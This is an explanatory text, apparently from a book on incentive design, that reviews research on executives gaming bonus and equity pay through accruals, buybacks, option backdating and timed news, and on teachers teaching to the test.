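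A hypothetical manager earns a bonus of 1% of profit between $10 million and $20 million. The manager can shift up to $3 million of profit between years and is sure that next year's profit will be $14 million before any shifting.

| Unmanaged profit this year | Best choice | Reported this year, then next year | Bonuses over the two years | Bonuses with no shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Subtract $3 million | $5 million, $17 million | $0 + $70,000 = $70,000 | $0 + $40,000 = $40,000 |
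| $14 million | Add $3 million | $17 million, $11 million | $70,000 + $10,000 = $80,000 | $40,000 + $40,000 = $80,000 |
| $23 million | Subtract $3 million | $20 million, $17 million | $100,000 + $70,000 = $170,000 | $100,000 + $40,000 = $140,000 |

If this year's profit is $8 million, the manager could reach the threshold by moving $3 million from next year. She would earn a $10,000 bonus this year, but next year's reported profit would fall to $11 million and that year's bonus to $10,000. The $20,000 total is less than she would get by doing nothing. Taking a bath pays best because each dollar she moves from this year to next adds one cent to next year's bonus and takes nothing from this year's.

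With $14 million in profit, shifting some of it between years doesn't change the manager's total bonus. She still prefers to bring profit forward because she gets the money sooner, and a bonus this year is more certain than one next year. The middle prediction is the weakest of the three because a manager who is patient and confident about next year has almost no reason to bring profit forward.

The point at which the manager switches from subtracting profit to adding it, which Healy calls $L'$, can differ from $10 million. It depends on her patience, her attitude to risk and her expectations for next year, so someone who knew only the contract could not calculate it. If the manager in the example values a dollar next year at 90 cents now, $L'$ is $12.4 million. With an unmanaged profit of $12 million, she could report it unchanged and earn a $20,000 bonus, but she does better to report $9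 million, lose this year's bonus and collect $70,000 next year.

Now suppose the contract also pays a lump sum of $100,000 once profit reaches $10 million. The best choice with $8 million of unmanaged profit changes completely:

| Reported this year | Bonus this year | Reported next year | Bonus next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0 | $17 million | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| $8 million | $0 | $14 million | $140,000 | $140,000 |
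| $10 million | $100,000 | $12 million | $120,000 | $220,000 |

The manager now adds $2 million to reach the threshold. Any lump sum above $50,000 would change her mind. If her unmanaged profit were $6 million, though, she could report at most $9 million, so she would still take a bath. She can reach the threshold only if her unmanaged profit is at least $7 million, so the direction of the gaming now switches at that point. Two managers whose unmanaged profits differ by a few hundred thousand dollars can have incentives to shift millions in opposite directions.

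### Healy's test

Healy found usable bonus contracts for 94 of the 250 largest American industrial companies as of 1980. The data cover 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980, and 447 of these come from plans with a cap. For each year, he worked out the threshold and any cap from the contract's definitions.

Company accounts don't show discretionary accruals, so Healy used total accruals, the whole difference between reported profit and cash flow. He grouped the years into those with reported profit below the threshold, those with cash flow above the cap, and the rest. He expected managers to record the lowest accruals in the first two groups.

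Accruals were lower on average in years below the bonus threshold. Among plans without a cap, they averaged −3.7% of total assets in those years and −1.6% in other years. Negative accruals are normal because depreciation lowers profit without using cash. But the share of years with negative accruals was about the same in both groups, at 62% and 64%. The pattern was stronger among plans with a cap. Across all plans, the clearest differences were in inventory changes, which added 2.5% of assets to profit in years between the threshold and the cap, compared with 1.0% below the threshold and 0.8% above the cap.

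Healy also looked at 342 announced changes in accounting method, such as a new way of depreciating machines. Companies made more of these changes after they introduced or altered a bonus plan, but managers did not choose methods that lowered profit in the years when the theory predicted they would. Healy suggests that changing methods is a clumsy way to move profit between years, because a company can't easily change back the next year. Managers can adjust ordinary accruals every year without announcing anything.

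### Why accrual measures can mislead

Total accruals include many entries that nobody chose, and Healy admits that this could produce his results without any gaming. Suppose two companies each have $11 million in cash flow and a threshold of $10 million. One has to write off $2 million of spoiled stock, so it reports $9 million. The write-off makes its accruals negative, as the theory predicts for companies below the threshold, but it also put the company below the threshold in the first place. A researcher who sorts companies by reported profit will therefore find low accruals below the threshold even if every manager is honest.

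Sorting by cash flow causes a similar problem at the cap. If demand is unexpectedly high, a company sells down its inventory, which raises cash flow and lowers inventory accruals. The company then looks like one whose managers are hiding profit above the cap.

To deal with this, Healy compared companies whose bonus plans had a cap with companies that had similar cash flows but no cap. He divided the years above the cap into ten groups by cash flow and matched each group with years from uncapped plans. In nine of the ten pairs, accruals were lower at the companies with a cap. When he repeated the comparison for years in which profit had not reached the cap, accruals were higher at the companies with a cap in nine of ten pairs. A surge in demand should affect both kinds of company equally, so this is better evidence than the original sorting. He could not make the same comparison for the threshold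 because every plan had one.

Later researchers usually try to estimate the discretionary part. A common method, which Jennifer Jones published in 1991, predicts a company's normal accruals from its change in sales and its plant and equipment, and treats the remainder as abnormal. The remainder includes everything the prediction misses, so a company that gives its customers longer to pay in order to win a large contract will seem to have inflated its profit. Such errors are especially likely in unusually good or bad years, when companies are also most likely to be above the cap or below the threshold.

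### Three retests

*Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings* (Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, 1995) repeated Healy's test with confidential data on executives' bonuses. In most of Healy's contracts, the formula set only the maximum size of a fund, which a committee of directors then divided among the executives. The new data showed whether executives had actually received nothing, the maximum or something in between. Holthausen and his coauthors also used estimated discretionary accruals in place of total accruals. They confirmed that executives who had reached their maximum bonus held profit down, but found no sign that those below the threshold held it down too. They concluded that Healy's result below the threshold probably came from his method.

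Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995), in *Additional evidence on bonus plans and income management*, studied 102 firms from 1980 to 1990. They sorted the firms by profit before discretionary accruals, which avoids sorting by a figure that managers have already adjusted. When this profit was below the bonus threshold, managers tended to add to it, the opposite of what Healy predicted. Gaver and her coauthors took this as evidence that managers smooth profit, raising it in bad years and lowering it in good ones, regardless of the bonus contract.

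Gaver's method is also biased, but in the opposite direction from Healy's. If a researcher overestimates a company's discretionary accruals by $1 million, the estimate of its unmanaged profit will be $1 million too low. The same error will put some companies below the threshold and make their profits look inflated. Healy's sorting tends to produce negative accruals below the threshold and Gaver's tends to produce positive ones, so neither result is conclusive evidence of what managers do there.

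Smoothing could also explain the finding at the cap, since both theories predict that managers will lower reported profit there. Healy's comparison with uncapped companies helps distinguish the two, because smoothing alone would lead managers with equally high cash flows to lower profit just as much without a cap.

The third retest, Guidry, Leone and Rock's *Earnings-based bonus plans and earnings management by business-unit managers* (1999), used the internal records of a large conglomerate whose managers earned bonuses on the profits of their own business units. The records showed each unit's figures separately, so gaming in opposite directions would not cancel out, as it could in the company totals in Oyer's study. The managers also had less reason than a chief executive to worry about the share price. The results supported Healy. Managers chose lower accruals when their bonus was out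 of reach or already at its maximum than when more profit would increase it.

All three tests that examined bonus limits directly found that managers hold profit down above a cap, which makes this the best supported of Healy's predictions. Findings about managers below the threshold conflict, and differences in contracts as well as methods may explain some of the conflict. Healy's formula pays nothing at the threshold and a little for each dollar above it, but many other plans pay a lump sum for reaching the threshold. Cheng, Harford and Zhang (2015), in *Bonus-Driven Repurchases*, found that among firms that disclosed the figures, a chief executive who just reached the threshold stood to receive an average bonus of 42% of salary. Under a plan like that, managers slightly below the threshold should push profit up and those far below should push it down, so an average over both groups could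 show either effect.

### Profits that land just above the goal

Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017), in *Compensation goals and firm performance*, looked for bunching in reported results, which avoided the problem of estimating accruals. Since 2006, American companies have had to disclose more about executives' bonus plans, in a standard format. A typical plan has a threshold, a higher target, and a cap.

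The steps in a bonus plan can be large. Under the bookseller Barnes & Noble's 2012 plan, an executive received 62.5% of the target bonus if operating profit was just under the target, and 100% if it reached the target. The bonus did not increase again until profit was 12.5% above the target, and then it rose only to 108.5%. Other companies use a sliding scale, on which a small shortfall reduces the bonus only slightly.

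The main sample in the 2016 draft of the article contains 5,810 awards to chief executives at 974 firms between 2006 and 2012. Nearly half depended at least partly on earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. Bennett and his coauthors subtracted each target from the reported result and drew a histogram of the differences. They fitted a smooth curve on each side of zero and found that the two curves did not meet, because more firms had just beaten their targets than had just missed them. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where two of the researchers worked, many firms hit the target exactly or beat it by a penny a share, and very few fell a penny short.

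The jump was clear for EPS targets, but the same test found no statistically significant jump for sales or profit targets. A second test drew 1,000 random samples of the results and compared the average number just above the target with the average number just below it. It found a significant jump for all three measures, but drawing more samples from the same data shrinks the test's margin of error, so that significance means little.

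Executives also bunched less when the contract made it harder to land just above the goal. When a bonus depended on how a firm ranked against its competitors, there was no excess of firms just above the goal. Executives can't aim for a rank very precisely because competitors don't publish their final results until two or three months after the year ends. Bunching was also clearer for bonuses that depended on one measure than for those that depended on several, since it is hard to land just above two targets at once, but a regression in the same draft did not confirm this difference.

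Most of the contracts in the sample had no jump in pay at the target, so the payout schedule explains only part of the bunching. In some plans the bonus rose more slowly above the target than below it, which gave executives less reason to go far beyond it. They may also have wanted to avoid a harder target the next year. Executives who missed the target could also lose their jobs. After adjusting for the firm's share returns and other factors, Bennett and his coauthors estimate that a miss raised the chance of a forced departure in the following year by 1.5 percentage points, more than doubling it. The estimate is based on only 31 forced departures, but it suggests that a target can matter for reasons outside the payout schedule.

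Honest effort could produce some of the same pattern, as it could for salespeople near a quota. To find out how firms reached their goals, Bennett and his coauthors compared firms that just met them with firms that just missed. Firms that just beat an EPS goal had higher abnormal accruals than those that just missed. This is consistent with gaming, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

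### Cutting research and buying back shares

Managers can also raise profit by spending less. Accounting rules generally require a company to count research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, even if the benefits arrive ten years later. Canceling a $2 million project therefore adds $2 million to this year's profit before tax. A manager can adjust many accruals after the year has ended and the shortfall is known, but has to cut spending before the year ends. Cutting research can also do more damage, because a canceled project may be lost for good, while an optimistic estimate of bad debts reverses the next year.

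In Bennett's data, firms that had just beaten an EPS goal had increased their research spending by less, relative to their assets, than firms that had just missed. Firms that had just beaten a profit goal showed the same pattern in selling and administrative costs, which include advertising. Some of this restraint may have been sensible, and spending totals can't separate waste from useful projects. But in surveys, most executives admit they would give up some long-term value for smoother profits.

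A share buyback can raise earnings per share (EPS) even if profit falls. Suppose a company with 100 million shares expects a profit of $98 million, or 98 cents a share, and its chief executive gets a bonus if EPS reaches $1. Early in the year, the company spends $60 million to buy back 4 million shares at $15 each. It loses $1 million in interest on the cash, so profit falls to $97 million. Divided among the remaining 96 million shares, that gives an EPS of $1.01. The chief executive earns the bonus although the company has made less money. Anyone who looks at how EPS is calculated can foresee this possibility.

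Cheng and her coauthors read 12,476 annual filings from 1,423 companies, covering 1993 to 2007. Companies bought back shares in 52% of the years in which the chief executive's bonus depended on earnings per share, and in 41% of the years in which it did not. The difference remained when the researchers compared companies with and without such a bonus that were equally likely to have one, based on their size, profitability and other characteristics.

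Their most direct test uses 185 companies that disclosed the EPS threshold. For each year, they estimated what EPS would have been without a buyback by adding back the repurchased shares and the interest lost on the cash. When this estimate was less than 15% below the threshold, the company bought back shares 75% of the time, compared with 60% in other years. When a buyback carried a company over the threshold, the chief executive would otherwise have lost a bonus of $1.14 million on average.

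However, a margin of 15% is wide. Companies that bought back shares typically repurchased about 3% of their market value in a year. Spread evenly over the year, that would raise EPS by only about 1.5%, so most companies in the "just below" group could not have reached the threshold that way. Bennett's results also fit this explanation poorly, because firms that had just beaten their EPS goals had bought back fewer shares than those that had just missed. Some of the conflict may arise because firms that tried a buyback and still fell short would be counted among those that just missed.

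Buybacks made to earn a bonus do not necessarily harm shareholders. *Stock Repurchases and Executive Compensation Contract Design* (Young and Yang, 2011) also found more buybacks at firms with EPS-based pay, in a smaller sample of British companies, but concluded that shareholders gained overall. Firms that bought back shares had larger increases in total payouts, and among firms with surplus cash, buybacks tracked cash performance more closely at those with EPS targets. Managers returned cash to shareholders that they might otherwise have kept or wasted. Cheng and her coauthors found less benefit. Share returns are usually abnormally high for a few years after a buyback, perhaps because managers buy when the price is low, but this was not true of companies with EPS-based bonuses.

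Boards rarely addressed the problem. Fewer than 0.5% of the filings mentioned that a buyback could affect the bonus. Some directors may not have noticed it, and others may have accepted it because companies have many good reasons to buy back shares, and it is hard to write a contract that separates those buybacks from ones made to earn a bonus.

### Bonus targets and analysts' forecasts

Chief executives also have profit targets that are not in their contracts. Financial analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings per share (EPS), and the share price often falls if the company misses them. In *Earnings per share targets and CEO incentives*, Armstrong, Chau and colleagues (2025) compared how often chief executives met these forecasts with how often they met the EPS targets in their bonus plans. According to Binghamton University, where one of the researchers works, the data include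 nearly 1,000 observations from 276 firms between 2006 and 2020, and the definition of EPS was the same or similar for both targets in every case.

Most chief executives met the analysts' final forecast, but they were unlikely to meet a bonus target that was higher than the forecast. They may have tried hardest to satisfy the stock market, since much of their wealth depends on the share price. If so, someone who predicted their behavior from the bonus plan alone would often wrongly expect reported profits to cluster at the bonus target instead of the forecast.

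The comparison favors the forecasts, however, because analysts can revise them until just before the company reports its results, while the board fixes the bonus target early in the year. If business then goes badly, analysts lower their forecasts, and the company will often meet the forecast but miss the target, even if its chief executive cares equally about both.

Executives who miss a bonus target also tend to lose less pay than one might expect. Nearly all the chief executives in the study received some EPS-based cash bonus, even when they missed the analysts' forecast. Those whose bonus target was easier to reach than the forecast tended to receive more total pay for the year. Armstrong and his coauthors suggest that boards often use easy targets to pay more while seeming to reward performance. In *Beating the Target*, Kim and Yang (2010) had already found that large American companies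 consistently set EPS targets below analysts' forecasts. Saliba and Herrera, of the advisory firm ISS-Corporate, report that 68% of companies reached their target for profit-based goals in 2022 and 25% reached the maximum. At that rate, the incentive to hold profit back at the cap would be common.

Executives can also influence the profit target before the year's work begins, and those who get it lowered may not need to shift any profit. Martin, Seo and colleagues found in *Earnings Performance Targets in Annual Incentive Plans and Management Earnings Guidance* that boards rely on information from both management and analysts when they set profit targets. A related paper, *Pessimistic Earnings Guidance before Annual Incentive Plan Approval*, reports that managers tend to issue pessimistic profit forecasts shortly before directors meet to approve the bonus plan. Analysts then lower their own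 forecasts, which boards commonly use as a starting point. The pessimism appeared when the bonus depended on measures such as EPS but not when it depended on revenue, which suggests that managers were not simply being cautious at the start of the year.

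## Executives paid in shares: grant dates, vesting dates and the share price

Executives' annual bonuses depend on a whole year's profit, but the value of their shares and stock options depends on the share price on a few particular days. Executives can gain by moving the price on one of those days or by changing which day counts.

### When executives want a low share price

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The company usually sets this equal to the market price on the grant date, the day it awards the option. The executive can't use the option until it vests, and most grants take three to five years to vest in full. She can then exercise it by paying the exercise price for a share. If the share price is $P$ and the exercise price is $X$, she makes $P - X$ on each option, or nothing if $P$ is below $X$. She therefore wants a low share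 price on the grant date and a high one when she sells.

Suppose a board decides to grant 100,000 options when the shares trade at $30, and a month earlier they traded at $20. Backdating means putting the earlier date on the grant. These figures come from a 2006 Wall Street Journal article by Charles Forelle and James Bandler, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Wall Street Journal, by The Wall Street Journal* (2007).

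| | Dated on the day of the decision | Dated a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise price | $30 | $20 |
| Profit if the share price rises to $50 | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Profit if it stays at $30 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Profit if it falls to $25 | $0 | $500,000 |

The earlier date is worth an extra $1 million at any later share price of $30 or more. With the true date, the share price would have to reach $60 for the executive to earn what the earlier date pays at $50. Options are supposed to reward executives only if the shares rise, but the backdated ones make money even if the shares fall to $25.

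### Share prices that rose after grants

Yermack (1996), in *Good Timing*, studied 620 option awards that Fortune 500 companies made to their chief executives between 1992 and 1994. Over the 50 trading days after an award, the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2% on average. A committee of directors formally makes these awards, but Yermack found that executives often propose the terms. He inferred from the dates of earnings announcements that chief executives were getting their options shortly before good news.

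The awards stayed secret for many months, as Yermack noted in a 1995 draft, so news of them can't have led investors to buy the shares. The secrecy also made it possible to choose the grant date afterward, but nearly ten years passed before an economist proposed this explanation.

In *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, Lie (2004) examined 5,977 awards from 1992 to 2002. He calculated abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that general market movements do not predict. For awards whose date varied from year to year, the average abnormal return was −3% over the 30 trading days before the award, +2% over the ten days after it and almost another 2% over the following 20. This pattern grew stronger over the period, even after Yermack had drawn attention to it. It was much weaker for awards that companies made at about the same time every year.

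Executives would have needed remarkable foresight to pick such good dates in advance. Lie suggested that someone had looked back over past share prices and picked a date when the price was low. To test this, he examined the part of each share's return that market movements predict. An executive may know that her company is about to report good results, but she probably doesn't know whether the whole market will rise over the next two days. Someone choosing a date in hindsight can take advantage of both the company's results and the market's rise.

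Lie compared each award date with five random dates at the same company. Awards whose dates varied tended to come after weak market-wide returns and just before strong ones. Either executives could forecast the market over a few days, or companies had chosen some of the dates afterward. Lie thought the second explanation more likely, but he couldn't rule out the first, and he couldn't tell from his averages which companies had chosen dates afterward.

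### The two-day reporting rule

A change in the law provided a better test. Executives had often waited until after the end of the company's financial year to report their options. From August 29, 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, required them to report a grant within two business days. An executive who reports within a day has almost no past prices to choose from, but she can still time the grant to come before good news, so the rule should have made little difference if Yermack's explanation were right.

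Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared grants at large companies before and after the rule change. Before the change, abnormal returns averaged −5.6% in the 30 trading days up to the grant and +3.7% in the 30 days afterward. Under the new rule, the averages were −1.0% and +1.0%. Heron and Lie estimate that about 80% of the pattern disappeared.

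They then took 3,735 grants made under the new rule, at companies of all sizes, and sorted them by how long the executive took to report them:

| Trading days from grant to report | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after the grant |
|---|---|---|
| One or less | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Two | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| Three | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| More than three | −3.1% | +7.3% |

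Neither figure in the top row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Accounting scandals at companies such as Enron had made investors more watchful by 2002. That might explain some of the overall decline, but it can't explain why the pattern depended on the reporting delay.

The 80% figure applies only to large companies. At smaller ones, shares still rose by an abnormal 3.9% in the 30 days after grants made under the new rule, and Heron and Lie had no earlier figures to compare this with. Backdating doesn't explain a small price rise that followed reports of some grants. Heron and Lie suggest that investors had learned to buy when they saw that an executive had received options.

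Anyone who read an option plan could have predicted that executives would want a low share price on the grant date. The plans that Lie read also left room for backdating, because they set the exercise price at the market price on the grant date but did not say that this date couldn't come before the decision to grant the options. Yet the economists who studied these grants in the 1990s looked for well-timed awards and news. They were right that executives sought a low price on the grant date, but they missed backdating, the main method. Backdating also depended on a reporting rule that was not in the contract.

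### How common backdating was and how it ended

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how many grants companies had manipulated. If a company chooses dates honestly, its shares should do worse in the month after a grant than in the month before about half the time. Suppose that companies manipulate a fraction $p$ of grants, and that the shares always do better after those. The fraction of all grants followed by a worse month is then

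$$q = \tfrac12(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 2q .$$

In 39,888 grants from 1996 to 2005, $q$ was about 43.2%, which makes $p$, the estimated share of grants that were manipulated, 13.6%. Among unscheduled grants with an exercise price equal to the market price, the estimated share was 23.0% before the two-day reporting rule and 10.0% after it. Under the rule, it was 7.0% for grants that executives reported on time and 19.9% for those they reported late. Heron and Lie estimate that 29.2% of the 7,774 companies manipulated at least one grant.

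The formula can't distinguish backdating from awards made just before good news, or from innocent awards made after a fall in the share price. Such awards probably add little to the overall estimate, because the estimate for grants reported within one day was only 0.3%. The overall estimate could also be too low, since shares don't always do better in the month after a backdated grant.

Boards could have openly granted options with a lower exercise price, but accounting rules would have made them record the discount as an expense. They would also have risked losing a tax deduction and annoying shareholders. Backdating hid the discount. The SEC accused the software company Peregrine Systems of understating its expenses by about $90 million in this way.

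The public learned of the practice mainly from the Wall Street Journal. Forelle and Bandler reported that the employment agreement of William McGuire, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealth, let him choose the dates of his own grants by telling a director orally. His 1997, 1999 and 2000 grants all carried the date of the year's lowest closing price, probably because he used this power. UnitedHealth called its process appropriate.

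At another company, Affiliated Computer Services, they put the odds of the chief executive's six well-timed grants at around one in 300 billion if the dates were random. The company replied that it granted options when the price had dipped, and the chief executive denied any backdating. Granting options after dips would explain why prices fell before the grants, but not why they rose so consistently afterward. He would have made only about 15% less if each grant had been priced at that year's average, because most of his gains came from the long rise in the share price.

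Choosing a low exercise price was not in itself illegal. *SEC Enforcement Trends, 2009*, a review by the law blog SEC Actions, explains that most of the SEC's cases alleged fraud because companies had left the cost of the discount out of their accounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options*, the SEC had as many as 160 investigations open at the peak. By November 2007 it had brought civil actions against seven companies and 26 former executives.

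The SEC's *Spotlight on Stock Options Backdating* lists the outcomes. McGuire settled for $468 million, then the largest settlement in a backdating case. A jury convicted Gregory Reyes, the former chief executive of the technology company Brocade, in 2007, and a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison and a $15 million fine. An appeals court overturned that verdict, but a second jury convicted him in 2010. The same year, the SEC dropped its case against four officers of the chipmaker Broadcom after unfavorable rulings and comments from the court. Heron and Lie's estimate that 29.2% of companies manipulated grants amounts to over 2,200 companies, most of which never faced a case.

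### Cutting investment when shares vest

Once shares or options vest, executives have good reason to sell some so that less of their wealth depends on one company, and they want the share price to be high when they sell. A researcher can't measure the effect of this incentive just by comparing the quarters when executives sell with the quarters when they don't. A chief executive who learns that her company's prospects are poor may sell shares and cut investment for that reason alone.

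Edmans, Fang and Lewellen therefore looked at when shares and options were due to vest in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016). Boards mostly fix vesting dates several years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to depend on the company's current prospects. The study used 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more equity that quarter, 16% of the average amount. Growth in their companies' spending on research and equipment was also lower, by an annualized 0.2% of assets. This is about $1.8 million a year at a median-sized company, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets.

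Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts, and to beat analysts' forecasts narrowly, in quarters when more equity vested. *Executive equity incentives and opportunistic manager behavior* (2021) points out that people like to beat targets even when no money depends on it. But that motive should be just as strong in quarters when nothing vests.

Boards may have scheduled vesting for times when they expected fewer good investments. To check this, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen counted only grants at least two years old, because a board can hardly forecast a particular quarter that far ahead. The link between vesting and lower investment remained. Ladika and Sautner provide stronger evidence against this explanation from hundreds of companies that removed the vesting periods on their options to avoid a drop in reported income under a new accounting rule. The rule took effect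 at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial years ended. Chief executives whose options vested early cut investment, reported higher short-term profits and then sold more shares.

As with research spending near a bonus goal, we can't tell from the totals whether the canceled investments were worth making. But Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found no improvement in operating costs or sales growth, so the cuts don't seem to have been part of a wider effort to run the company better.

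The last section covered chief executives who used share buybacks to reach a profit target. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) reports that chief executives also sell their own shares soon after the company buys back stock. Companies often justify buybacks by saying that the shares are cheap, but a chief executive who believed this would have reason to keep her own.

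### Good news in vesting months

Changing the date of an announcement is easier than canceling a project, and it is usually legal. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) studied 337,547 news releases, separating those whose timing a chief executive can probably control, such as product announcements, from those whose dates are mostly fixed, such as annual meetings.

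Chief executives sold equity in 57% of the months in which their shares vested. In months when the vesting schedule predicted a sale, companies issued 0.57 more news releases with flexible timing, or 20% of the monthly average, but no more with inflexible timing. The extra news was positive. Companies released less news than usual in the months before and after, so they seem to have moved some announcements into the vesting month.

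A flexible release in a vesting month produced an abnormal return of 0.4% over 16 days, which shrank to 0.25% after 31 days. Chief executives who sold shares after such a release typically did so within five days. An average of $5.26 million of a chief executive's equity vested each year, so a 0.4% price rise would be worth $21,040 to one who sold all of it at the higher price. The researchers do not regard this as a major cost to shareholders as a group. The losers are mainly people who traded or made other decisions while the company was holding the news back.

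Daines, McQueen and Schonlau studied options with a fixed grant date and found that companies tended to issue pessimistic profit forecasts before these dates and optimistic ones afterward. Fixing the date in advance prevents backdating, but executives can still try to lower the price on that date. The two studies support the prediction that executives will want bad news before a grant and good news before a sale.

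### Does share-based pay lead to accounting fraud?

Some chief executives who delay a press release or cancel a project to raise the share price might also falsify the accounts. Early studies disagreed about whether those with more shares and options do this more often. According to Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, Bergstresser and Philippon (2006) found more earnings management (shifting reported profit) where chief executives had more equity, Burns and Kedia (2006) found more misreporting where they had large holdings of vested options, and Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006) found no link between equity and accounting fraud.

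The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Earnings management can be legal, so Bergstresser and Philippon could be right that equity encourages it even if equity has no effect on fraud. Different kinds of companies also pay their executives differently, which can create a misleading correlation between equity and either outcome.

Suppose there are 200 fast-growing companies, of which 10% have to correct their accounts, and 200 mature companies, of which 2% do. Within each group, how much equity the chief executive owns makes no difference. But 150 of the growing companies and only 50 of the mature ones pay mostly in equity.

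| | Companies paying mostly in equity | Companies paying mostly in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections at growing companies | 15 of 150 | 5 of 50 |
| Corrections at mature companies | 1 of 50 | 3 of 150 |
| All corrections | 16 of 200 (8%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |

Equity pay seems to double the rate of corrections, although it has no effect on them. A researcher can avoid this mistake by comparing growing companies only with growing companies, and mature ones only with mature ones. But real companies differ in many ways at once, and few pairs are alike in all of them. With propensity-score matching, the researcher uses all the observed characteristics to estimate how much equity pay each chief executive would be expected to have, then compares chief executives with similar expected amounts but different actual ones.

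Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (2010), used this method on a broader sample than earlier studies. They counted corrected accounts, SEC enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits as irregularities. After matching, they found no sign that companies whose chief executives had more equity had more irregularities, and some evidence that they had fewer.

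Matching can account only for characteristics that researchers observe. Armstrong and his coauthors checked how sensitive their results were to hidden differences, but couldn't measure those differences directly. All three kinds of irregularity also leave out undiscovered fraud. Still, the result is good reason to doubt the simple claim that more equity leads to more fraud, since the earlier correlations could have come from the kinds of companies that pay in equity.

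Whether share-based pay encourages fraud may depend on when the executive can sell. A chief executive who must hold her shares for ten years could lose heavily if a fraud comes to light, while one who can sell hers next month may have done so and left by then. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen suggest that studies of executives' total equity reach conflicting results because they combine these two incentives. Burns and Kedia's result concerned options that executives could already exercise, and another study that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen summarise linked corporate fraud to vested shares.

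Equity can also discourage fraud by making an executive's wealth riskier. Options partly offset this, because their holder gains if the share price rises but loses nothing further once it is below the exercise price. Armstrong and Larcker studied these risk-taking incentives with two other researchers in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (2013), and this time they found a link between equity pay and misreporting. A contract that pays in options may therefore encourage misreporting more than one that pays the same amount in shares.

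Jayaraman and Milbourn, in *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, found that chief executives with stronger equity incentives misreported more only where the auditor had little expertise in the company's industry. But companies choose their auditors, and a company with something to hide may avoid an expert.

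## Teachers paid by test scores: teaching what is tested

A school test covers only a small part of what pupils should learn, whereas annual profit is supposed to include all of a company's sales and costs. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores can therefore raise the scores by concentrating on the tested part, which is another case of the multitask problem. The evidence is better here than for salespeople or executives because economists have run trials that randomly assign schools to incentive pay. Schools with and without it should then be alike in other ways, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the pay.

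### How a test samples a subject

Suppose a year of math covers 200 skills, and the test has 40 questions, each on a different skill. If the 40 skills are a fair sample, a pupil who answers half the questions correctly has probably mastered about half of the 200.

This reasoning breaks down when teachers can predict which skills the test will cover. They often can, because test writers keep the papers similar so that scores remain comparable from year to year. Let $s$ be the share of all skills that the test covers, $T$ the share of the tested skills that pupils have mastered, and $U$ the share of the untested skills they have mastered. The score is $T$, but pupils' knowledge of the whole subject is $sT + (1-s)U$. The score therefore exaggerates their knowledge by

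$$T - [sT + (1-s)U] = (1-s)(T-U).$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.2. A class that starts with half of everything could end the year in several ways:

| | The 40 tested skills (and the score) | The other 160 skills | All 200 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After better teaching of everything | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After drilling the tested skills in extra lessons | 90% | 50% | 58% |
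| After drilling them in place of other lessons | 90% | 40% | 50% |

Drilling produces by far the highest scores, but pupils know the most when teachers teach everything better. In the last row, pupils know no more math than they did at the start. The last column shows what they would get on average on a second test, with 40 skills drawn at random from the 200. If nobody's pay depended on that test, teachers would have no reason to drill for it.

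Researchers call the exaggeration score inflation. A common remedy is to align the test with the curriculum, so that teaching to the test means teaching the curriculum, but Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that this is not enough. In the example, all 40 skills belong to the curriculum, but a score of 90% is still 32 or 40 points too high.

A teacher can also raise pupils' scores without teaching them any more of the subject, by taking five minutes to explain that they should guess when they don't know an answer. On a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a pupil who knows 40 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 40. If she guesses the other 60, she will get about 15 of them right and score about 55.

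### Second tests in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test with consequences for schools. Its pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no reward attached. Education Week (2008) reported that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on the national one. Koretz, who compared the results, thought the two should have moved roughly together and called the state gains "bogus". In Texas in the 1990s, minority pupils made large gains on the state test and much smaller ones on the national test.

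*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) cites an estimate by Koretz that scores in Kentucky rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations (SD) on the test that decided teachers' rewards, with much smaller effects on another test. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the distribution to above about 54% of the others, so a gain of 0.5 SD is large.

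Differences in content or in pupils' effort between the two tests could explain part of the gap. Koretz told Education Week that few studies had compared tests in this way. Doubts about rising scores go back at least to 1987, when John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, published a study of why pupils in so many places seemed to be above average. Richard Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence that high stakes cause such results is weak.

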